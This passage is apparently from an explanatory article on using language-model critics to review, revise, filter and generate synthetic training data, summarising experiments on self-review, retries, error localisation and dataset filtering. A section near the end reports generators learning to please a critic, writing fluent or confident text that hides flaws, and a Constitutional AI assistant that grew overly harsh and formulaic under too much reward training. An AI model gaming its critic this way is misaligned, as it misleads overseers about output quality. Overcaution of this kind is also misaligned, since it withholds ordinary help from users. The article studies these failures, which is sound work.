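Tanveer separates which answers the reviewer rejects from how often a changed answer becomes correct. The reviewers clearly differed in how many correct answers they rejected. Half of the answers that changed after a gpt-oss-20b critique became correct, compared with 26% after self-review, but so few answers changed that this difference could be due to chance.

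When Gemini reviewed its own work, it wrongly criticized 18 right answers but changed only three of them, and all three became wrong. If it had changed all 18 with the same result, accuracy would have dropped to 43%, below the 52% it achieved with no review.

One of the three was a problem whose correct answer was 17. Gemini, as reviewer, objected that the solution assumed 17 sets of three points would always give 17 different circles. It cited the nine-point circle, a real theorem about triangles, to argue that there must be fewer. Gemini then changed the answer to 7.

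The title attributes gpt-oss-20b's better choice of rejections to its capability, but gpt-oss-20b also comes from a different developer than Gemini, so greater independence could explain the result. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews hit a provider's limit and counted as acceptances, which could have reduced both its false rejections and the number of errors it caught.

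The best choice of reviewer may depend on whether rejected answers are revised or discarded. If Tanveer had discarded every rejected answer, self-review would have left 41 answers, 34 of them right (83%). Review by gpt-oss-20b would have left 72, with 51 right (71%). Someone who needs a clean set of answers and can easily generate more might therefore prefer self-review, which was stricter but less useful for revision.

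Revised answers also need another check before they are accepted. Of the 28 answers that gpt-oss-20b rejected, only 13 were right after revision.

### Revising a draft or starting again

A model that sees its failed attempt may repeat it. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small models up to eight retries at short programming tasks, stopping when a program passed the tests. In one condition, the model saw its failed program and the test results. In another, it saw only the original request. The 1.5B model solved 68.8% of the tasks with the feedback and 74.9% without it. Models that saw their failed program wrote an almost identical one in 33 to 68% of retries, compared with 2 to 14% when they started again from the request.

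The disadvantage shrank as the models' first attempts improved, and at 7B the two methods were about equal. With stronger models, revision can work better. In *Solvita* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 82.4% of one set of competitive programming problems when it patched its drafts and 75.8% when it rewrote the whole program on each retry. Rewriting often broke parts that had already worked. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) reports that one attempt at targeted repair fixed 18 of 27 nearly correct programs for specialised chips, while three fresh attempts by other systems solved 11.

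It therefore makes sense to start again when the draft is weak and to revise when a strong draft has one clear fault. However, Verma's models had real test results to work from, and the debugging system accepted a repair only after it passed numerical and other checks. A critic's claim can be false, so these findings may overstate how well revision works when a critique is the only guide.

Starting again also helps with exam questions because the teacher can ask for a different one instead of having the generator return to the one it got wrong.

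### Locating the error over several rounds

A model can go back to the first wrong step in a flagged solution and continue from there instead of rewriting the whole solution. In February 2026, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues tested this in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* with eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. Each model wrote its reasoning one complete step at a time. When a solution was flagged, the same model looked for the first wrong step, kept everything before it and generated the rest again.

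Keeping part of a flagged output and retrying from there worked well when the verdicts came from the answer key, with gains of 20 to 40%. A retry was two to four times as likely to succeed if the part the model kept had no errors. Models found an error-free part to restart from more often when they had written separate steps rather than continuous text.

The results changed when the models had to decide for themselves which answers were wrong. Samanta and colleagues tried a single review and three ways of combining nine reviews.

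| Rule for flagging an answer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single review finds an error | 68.3% | 66.9% | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Any of nine reviews does | 94.6% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 21.4% |
| Most of the nine do | 70.2% | 69.9% | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| All nine do | 34.7% | 94.6% | 3.5% | 6.0% |

Rules that caught many more wrong answers also left far fewer right answers alone, and every rule made a larger share of right answers wrong than it corrected of wrong answers. By Reitich's condition, a single review with the rates found here would lower the accuracy of any generator that is right more than about 36% of the time. The models also became worse at recognising right answers in later rounds, so a right answer was more likely to be rejected the longer it stayed in the loop.

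The way the loop ended helped indicate whether it had spoiled a right answer. When the model accepted an answer, the loop had spoiled 2.5% of right answers and repaired 6.4% of wrong ones. When the model reported an error but couldn't find a wrong step, the loop had spoiled 51.3% and repaired 2.0%. When the loop ran out of rounds, it had spoiled 77.4% and repaired 5.4%. Samanta and colleagues therefore returned to the first answer in the last two cases, and the system then repaired more answers than it spoiled in nearly every round. They chose this rule after seeing where the damage occurred, so new problems would give a fairer test of it.

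More rounds can't fix an error that the critic accepts. In *Verification Mirage*, models reviewed and revised their answers about medical images over five rounds. Depending on the image collection, 66.9 to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, and only 1.5 to 5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. When MirageCheck supplied the verdicts, accuracy stayed at 41.3%. MirageCheck cut false acceptance by about half, but the models still couldn't correct many of the newly flagged answers. Sending such answers to a person or discarding them is better than running a sixth round.

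### When to confirm, stop or discard

Confirming a flag before acting on it is most useful when good outputs are common and revision can spoil them. In the invented example with the better generator, suppose a second critic checks all 130 flags, keeps 90% of the true ones and dismisses 80% of the false ones. About 32 flawed questions and 19 good ones then go to revision. The reviser repairs about 16 of the flawed questions and spoils about 5 of the good ones, so the share of good questions rises from 95% to 96.1%. Without the second check, it would fall to 94.4%. The check adds one short call per flag.

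*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for olympiad proofs with an optional step in which a model reviews each reported flaw and deletes those that aren't real before the proof is revised. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five reviews, and rejects it if serious errors persist.

Confirming a flag matters less if the teacher plans to discard flagged questions, because a false flag then only means generating a replacement. It still matters if the false flags fall mainly on one kind of question, such as hard ones, because discarding those would leave a set that is too easy.

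*VeriMath* (2026), a generator of mathematics exam questions, combines revision with discarding. A question must pass three checks in a row. Each failure sends it back for revision and resets the count, and the system rejects it once it has used up its three repairs. If the critic in the invented example made independent errors on each check, three checks would reduce the share of flawed questions that pass from 30% to 2.7%, but only 73% of good questions would pass all three at the first attempt. In practice, more flawed questions would get through, because repeated reviews tend to miss the same errors. *VeriMath*'s main version also uses the same model to write and check the questions, with different prompts and settings.

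The evidence strongly favors stopping early. In Verma's experiment, about half of the gain from eight retries came in the first two. Tao and colleagues found almost no further improvement after the first revision. In *CyberCorrect* (2026), simple retrying made the output worse in 22.7% of corrections. This fell to 8.2% when the system stopped once progress stalled or the answer began to alternate, and restored an earlier version after a bad change. A sensible default is to save the original, allow one or two revisions, and check each new version in a fresh context.

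If the output still fails, a user who can do without it, such as someone building a question bank, can discard it. Someone who must give an answer should usually return to the original instead of keeping the last attempt. Discarding is also the better default for weak models. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* that small models often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones when they revised them.

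Outputs that are too valuable to discard should go to a person or to a check that doesn't rely on the same model's judgment. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, people without specialist training raised their average accuracy on the mathematics questions from 83% to 88% when they reconsidered their answers, while the models' accuracy hardly changed.

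## Using critic passes to make synthetic training data

Synthetic training data is text that one model writes for another model to learn from, such as exam questions with worked solutions. Critic passes suit this work because outputs are plentiful. Someone assembling thousands of questions can discard any that the critic flags and generate replacements instead of repairing them. Mistakenly flagging a good question therefore uses only a little extra computation.

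A false acceptance does more harm than usual in training data, because a model trained on a wrong answer key may repeat the mistake whenever the subject comes up. The same key used in one exam would mislead one class, and somebody would probably notice. Human checking doesn't remove the problem, since CriticGPT found serious flaws in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

### Which errors survive the critic

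Suppose a school wants to train a small tutoring model and has a generator write 10,000 questions with solutions. Of these solutions, 1,000 contain random slips, such as a lost minus sign. Another 500 contain a systematic error that the critic also tends to make, such as simplifying √x² to x even when x is negative. The critic catches 80% of the slips and 10% of the systematic errors, and it wrongly flags 8% of the correct solutions. The school discards everything the critic flags.

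| | Written | Discarded | Kept | Share of kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8,500 | 680 | 7,820 | 92.3% |
| Random slip | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Shared misconception | 500 | 50 | 450 | 5.3% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,530 | 8,470 | 100% |

The share of flawed questions falls from 15% to 7.7%, but the misconception's share of the flaws rises from 33% to 69%. Its share of the whole dataset also rises slightly, from 5% to 5.3%. Any kind of flaw will make up a larger share of the dataset if the critic flags it less often than it flags questions overall, which here is 15.3% of the time.

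The remaining errors may also do more damage than the same number of slips would. The 450 questions with the misconception all repeat the same wrong rule, so the tutoring model can learn it. Slips, such as a lost minus sign or an addition mistake, vary between solutions and give the model no single wrong rule to learn.

A second pass by the same critic would remove many of the remaining slips but few of the misconceptions. Suppose the school instead adds a critic from another developer that catches half of each kind of error and wrongly flags 8% of the good questions. If its errors are independent of the first critic's, 4.3% of the kept questions are flawed and 3.0% contain the misconception. The new critic may catch fewer than half, since models from different developers share many errors.

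### From seed material to a training run

A data pipeline starts with seed material for the generator, such as textbook pages or a list of topics. In *NeMo Data Designer*, Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) describe Nvidia's open-source software for building such pipelines. They advise fixing the mix of topics, difficulty and style before generation and passing each choice to the generator, instead of asking a model to "be diverse". The school should store these choices with each question so it can later check whether the critic has changed the mix.

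The seeds also need cleaning. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents another open-source pipeline, which removes passwords, personal details and toxic text before generating anything. The pipeline also stores the exact source passage with each item it generates. A later check for invented facts can then use the passage the generator saw instead of searching for a relevant one, which might return the wrong passage.

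The next step is to generate the questions. If the critic passes 84.7% of them, as in the example, the school needs about 11,800 candidates to end up with 10,000. It should first generate a small batch and read it, because a fault in the prompt will otherwise appear in thousands of questions.

Programs should check the candidates before any critic does, because they take little compute and apply the same rule every time. For the school, a program can confirm that each question has four different options, substitute the options into the equation and remove duplicates. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter check at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Poolside turns past changes to public software projects into programming tasks, and accepts a task only if the real solution passes the tests and an empty solution fails them. The second condition removes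 tasks whose tests would accept anything. Together with filters for popularity and code quality, these conditions reduced about 236,000 changes to between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks.

Each question that passes then goes to a critic in a fresh context, along with its source passage and a list of requirements. *STELLAR-E* (Sordo, Du and colleagues, 2026), a Deutsche Bank system for generating test questions, scores each requirement in a separate call so that one score doesn't influence the next. When calls are expensive, the critic can review only the doubtful cases. In CuratorKIT's toxicity check, for instance, a small classifier decides the clear cases, and the rest can go to a language model.

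Another call can then check the flags, 44% of which are false in the example. This is mainly worthwhile for kinds of question that the generator rarely gets right, because good samples of those are hard to replace.

When a flag is confirmed, the usual choice is to discard the item, or to revise it if it is rare or expensive to produce. Sordo and colleagues combine the two. Their critic scores each item from 1 to 10, and any item below 8 goes back to the generator with feedback. If it still scores below 8 after a set number of attempts, the system drops it.

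People should then audit samples of both the kept and the rejected questions. If the school reads 200 rejected questions from the example, it will find about 111 flawed ones, but only six or seven with the misconception. In 200 kept questions, it will find about 15 flawed ones, around 11 of them with the misconception. Auditing only the rejected questions would show how many of the critic's rejections are wrong, but would make the misconception look rare. CuratorKIT makes these audits easier by saving every rejected item with the reason and the step that rejected it.

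The last step is to train the model with and without the critic stage. A fair test needs three versions of the tutoring model, trained on:

- all 10,000 questions
- the 8,470 that the critic passed
- 8,470 chosen at random from the original 10,000

Comparing the last two models shows how the critic's choices affect the results when the amount of data is the same. The first model shows whether the school would have done better to keep everything. People should write or check the test questions for all three models. If the critic grades the test, the model trained on the critic's selections may score higher just by matching the critic's preferences.

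### Rewriting harmful answers with critiques

In 2022, Bai and colleagues used critiques to rewrite training data instead of filtering it. The supervised part of Constitutional AI worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected 182,831 prompts that invited harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest.
2. A model trained only to be helpful answered each prompt.
3. The same model criticised its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrote the answer. It did this four times per prompt, with a new draw each time.
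4. The researchers trained a model on the revisions from all four rounds. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that it would remain useful.

The model sometimes wrote a revision when the prompt called for a critique, or the reverse, so the researchers added worked examples to the prompts. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions scored higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness on a model trained to predict human preferences. Using more principles made the revisions more varied but not less harmful.

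Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary by asking models to rewrite their answers without one. Small models produced less harmful rewrites when they wrote a critique first, but for large models the critique made no noticeable difference. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The instruction to remove harmful content was probably enough to guide the rewrite, regardless of the critique. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

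That comparison covers only the quality of the revised answers, not whether training on critiqued rewrites produces a better model than training on direct ones. It is also weak evidence about exam questions, because a vague or exaggerated complaint about a harmful answer still leads to a safer one, while an inaccurate complaint about a correct answer key can make the key wrong.

### Sending a database back for another attempt

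*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) used a critic to improve small databases for testing text-to-SQL systems, which turn questions in ordinary language into queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. Testers run the system's query and compare its result with that of a reference query. A wrong query can return the right result by luck if the database has too few cases that distinguish the two queries, so SynSQL generates new databases to expose such errors.

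A model first selects the tables and columns that the question needs, and a second call fills them with data. A program then corrects simple faults, such as a row with too many values. The critic reads the question, any hint that comes with it, the database structure and the generated data. It gives a score from 1 to 10 for each of six qualities:

- agreement with the hint
- valid links between tables
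- coverage of the relevant columns
- complexity
- variety
- relevance to the question

If the average is at least 8, the system accepts the database. Otherwise, it returns the critic's feedback to the generator, for up to three rounds. In one case, the feedback was that the school codes in one table also had to appear in two others.

Habibollah and Rafiei measured success as the share of questions for which the reference query returned any data. On BIRD, a collection of questions about complex databases, adding the critic raised success from 67.86% to 73.60% when Qwen-3-8B generated the data. It helped GPT-4.1 Mini less because that model already did well. They acknowledge that this is a weak test, because a query can return data from a poor database. They also found that the databases, which are meant to expose wrong queries, exposed more of them when made with the critic.

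The critic's feedback comes with extra rounds of generation, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Selecting columns also had a large effect. With GPT-4.1 Mini, success rose from 71.25% to 82.07% when the generator received only the selected columns instead of the full database structure. Someone with a weak pipeline may therefore gain more by simplifying the generator's task than by adding a critic.

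Averaging the six scores can also hide a serious flaw. A database that gets 4 for its links and 9 for everything else averages 8.2 and passes, even though broken links may make it unusable. It is safer to have a program check the links and reject any database that fails, and to average only qualities that are matters of degree.

In a sample of 500 BIRD questions, SynSQL failed on 84. In 40 cases, the first step had left out a table or column that the reference query used. The other 44 involved unsuitable values, such as "owner" where the reference query looked for "OWNER". In 17 of these 44, the benchmark was ambiguous or inconsistent. The critic did not see the reference query, so it had no sure way to catch such mismatches. All this evidence concerns the quality of test data. The experiments did not include training a model on SynSQL's databases, so they can't show whether its critic would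 improve training data.

### Discarding most of what the generator writes

Nvidia used Data Designer to generate 300,000 candidate examples of text-to-SQL training data, and kept 96,500 of them. The pipeline first chose features such as the industry, difficulty and writing style of each example. A model then wrote a request, a database structure and a query in separate steps. The databases deliberately included irrelevant tables and messy values, such as dates stored as text, because real databases have them. Programs checked each query against the rules of its SQL dialect, and five critics scored its syntax and meaning.

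Greco and colleagues report that accuracy on BIRD rose from 26.77% to 41.80%, above the 38.25% of gpt-oss-120b. The gain reflects the new training data as a whole. Without a model trained on unfiltered candidates for comparison, we can't tell how much the critics contributed.

The same researchers advise against using a critic where a program can decide whether an output is acceptable. When they generated data in JSON, a format for structured information, a program checked each output against its required structure. They recommend language-model judges only for questions of meaning, and suggest separating the judge from the generator where possible so that the two are less likely to miss the same errors.

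Synthetic text made up about 13% of the training mix for Poolside's Laguna XS.2 model. Poolside uses judges during the generation process as well as at the end. Its Hive system passes each item between generators and judges for several rounds and can drop it after any step. In one type of pipeline, a judge scores an intermediate product, which goes on to the next generator only if its score is above a threshold. For example, if a model were writing a textbook chapter from an outline, a judge could reject a faulty outline before the model wrote the chapter and its exercises.

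Poolside also warns against giving the generator tasks it can't complete in one attempt, because this biases the data. It either splits such tasks up or uses a stronger generator. A critic can't fully make up for a weak generator, since the items that pass tend to be those that were easy to write.

Another judge helps train Poolside's models to follow instructions during long programming tasks. It splits the instructions into separate requirements, then scores a record of the agent's work against each one. Poolside compared the scores with human annotations, adjusted the judge's prompt and measured how closely several leading models agreed. In experiments with the training data, the models became better at following instructions and completing tasks. Those experiments varied the number of requirements and the choice of generator as well as the strictness of the filter, so the improvement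 can't be credited to the judge alone.

### Whether filtering improves the trained model

*FineInstructions* (2026) offers a more direct test. The researchers generated instructions and answers on the scale of pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. They used two source collections and trained models on the generated data with and without a step that judged and filtered it. Higher scores are better on all three tests.

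| Test | 23B collection, unfiltered | 23B collection, filtered | 300B collection, unfiltered | 300B collection, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval, standard questions | 30.1 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| MixEval, hard questions | 20.2 | 19.2 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| MT-Bench-101, conversation | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

In direct comparisons of the models' answers, the filtered model won 46.5% of the time with the smaller collection and 61.4% with the larger one. The paper concludes that filtering improves performance, but its results are mixed. Filtering raised the conversation scores and, with the larger collection, the win rate, but it did not consistently help on MixEval, whose questions have known answers. Language models graded both the conversations and the direct comparisons, so some of the improvement could come from the filter and the graders favoring the same kinds of answers.

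Filtering may depend on the rest of the pipeline to be useful. *S³-R1* (2026) describes training a model to search for information and answer questions in steps, using extra synthetic questions based on examples the researchers classed as hard. The model did worse when they skipped the final check, which removed noisy and unsolvable questions. It also did worse when they checked the questions but based them on easier examples. The model did not improve when they trained it on checked synthetic questions without the original data.

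The choice of judge can matter too. *MedSynth* (2025) generates conversations between doctors and patients with matching clinical notes, and a judge reviews the scenario for each pair. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, models trained on the data wrote worse notes from conversations. GPT-4o was also the generator, so the judge that shared the generator's weights gave better results than the more independent one. However, each version had only 246 samples.

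Filtering sometimes makes the trained model clearly worse. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on records of agents working at a computer's command line. The model scored 12.4% on a test of command-line tasks after training on every record, 6.74% after training on only completed attempts, and 5.06% after training on only successful ones. The researchers attribute the drop to losing more than half the data. Failed attempts may also contain useful steps, such as reading an error message and trying another command.

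That experiment filtered records by task success rather than a critic's judgment, but a strict critic could cause the same loss. The result doesn't show that successful records are worse than failed ones, because the filtered sets were smaller. A school that can generate replacements for discarded questions avoids this problem, but a team with a fixed number of expensive records may do better to keep some flawed ones.

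### Losing hard and unusual items

A critic is more likely to reject a correct solution that it can't follow. Suppose 850 of the school's 8,500 good questions are hard, and the critic wrongly flags 340 of them (40%). It also wrongly flags 340 of the 7,650 easier ones (4.4%), so its overall false-flag rate is still 8%. Removing the flagged questions reduces the share of hard questions among the good ones from 10% to 6.5%. The tutoring model then gets less practice on the material it most needs to practice, and the critic's overall scores don't show this.

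Greco and colleagues warn that filtering can remove difficult, rare and dialect-specific cases and leave a balanced dataset unbalanced. The school can check for this using the labels it stored with its questions. If filtering removed 40% of the hard questions but only 4% of the easy ones, a person should read the rejected hard questions. If most are sound, the school can restore them or use a stronger critic for that group. If most are flawed, it needs to generate more hard questions.

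Poolside had a similar problem with web pages. Strict rules for its earlier Laguna M.1 model had discarded useful pages along with bad ones, so the remaining high-quality text was repeated too often during training. For Laguna XS.2, Poolside removed only pages that were almost certainly worthless, about a quarter of the total, then ranked the rest and drew fewer from the lower ranks. This recovered roughly 34% of the high-quality pages that the older filters had excluded. Someone making synthetic data could use a critic's scores the same way, discarding only what is clearly wrong and giving doubtful items less weight.

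Another option is to make the surviving items harder. Sordo and colleagues use a model to rewrite questions to be more difficult, then keep those that a judge scores as hard enough. Real test questions were still slightly harder for models than the synthetic ones.

### Learning to please the critic

A pipeline that keeps whatever the critic scores highly also selects for anything else that raises the score, such as a confident tone or a long explanation. The problem gets worse when the generator learns from those scores. A generator trained to avoid the critic's flags may write better questions, but it may also write simpler ones or word a doubtful step so fluently that the critic misses it.

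In the second phase of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues had a model compare pairs of answers and choose the less harmful one according to a written principle. They trained a preference model on these choices, then used its scores as a reward for training the assistant. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock phrases to most of its answers to harmful prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea, then called the user "valued and worthy exactly as you are".

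Three changes seemed to help. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, combined the judgments from all 16 principles, and limited how strongly a single comparison could favour one answer. They judged most of these improvements by reading samples, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The school can watch for this by using a second critic, or people grading a sample, whose scores don't influence generation. If the first critic's scores keep rising while the independent scores stay level, the generator is probably learning the first critic's preferences. Sentences that recur across hundreds of questions are another warning sign.

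### When the critiques are the training data

A team training its own critic may use a stronger model's critiques as examples. Faulty critiques cause the same trouble as faulty questions, because the new critic may learn to report flaws that don't exist or to give the wrong reasons for real ones.

In 2024, Lan and colleagues tried to reduce these faults by combining several critics. Four models separately criticised each of about 32,100 answers. GPT-4 sorted their points by quality, dropped or corrected the faulty ones and merged the rest. The researchers then trained a small model on the combined critiques and compared it with models trained on each critic's output alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4 gave the critiques written by the model trained on the combined data 5.17, and those written by the model trained only on GPT-4's critiques 5.07. When other models used these critiques to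 revise mathematics and code, 20.9% of the revisions were correct with the combined-data model and 18.4% with the GPT-4-only model.

The next stage used reinforcement learning, which needed pairs of better and worse critiques. Since GPT-4 might have ranked a pair wrongly, Lan and colleagues had four small models each revise the original answer eight times using each critique. They kept a pair only if the critique GPT-4 had ranked higher led to better revisions on average.

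This check made a large difference. The trained critic's rating rose from 5.71 to 6.07 after reinforcement learning with the checked pairs, but fell to 4.84 with the unchecked ones. GPT-4 gave these ratings after helping to make the data, although it had human-written critiques for reference. The method can also miss a bad critique, since the reviser may correct the answer on its own.

Critiques are cheaper to make for problems with known solutions. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed a small model a mathematics problem, a correct solution and another model's attempt. The small model explained step by step why the attempt was right or wrong, without mentioning the correct solution, then gave a verdict. The researchers kept the critique only if the verdict was correct.

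Because the critique writer can see the correct answer, it can give the right verdict even if it identifies the wrong step as the error. Comparing a sample of the critiques with expert notes would show how often this happens.

The mix of verdicts also matters. Most of the attempts were wrong, so most critiques ended in "False". When Yang and colleagues used this unbalanced data for reinforcement learning, the critic tended to call every solution false. They corrected this by training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and they chose problems that the generator solved less than 60% of the time.

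The researchers used the critic's verdicts to weight a vote among 16 solutions to each problem. With a 1.5B model trained only on the critiques, the weighted vote was 55.5% accurate, about the same as an ordinary vote (55.7%). It reached 58.2% after reinforcement learning on the balanced data. With a 7B model, the weighted vote was 62.2% accurate after training on the critiques alone and 63.0% after reinforcement learning, compared with 61.8% for an ordinary vote. The critic wrote 16 critiques of every solution, or 256 per problem, so an ordinary vote with the same amount of computation could have used many more solutions.
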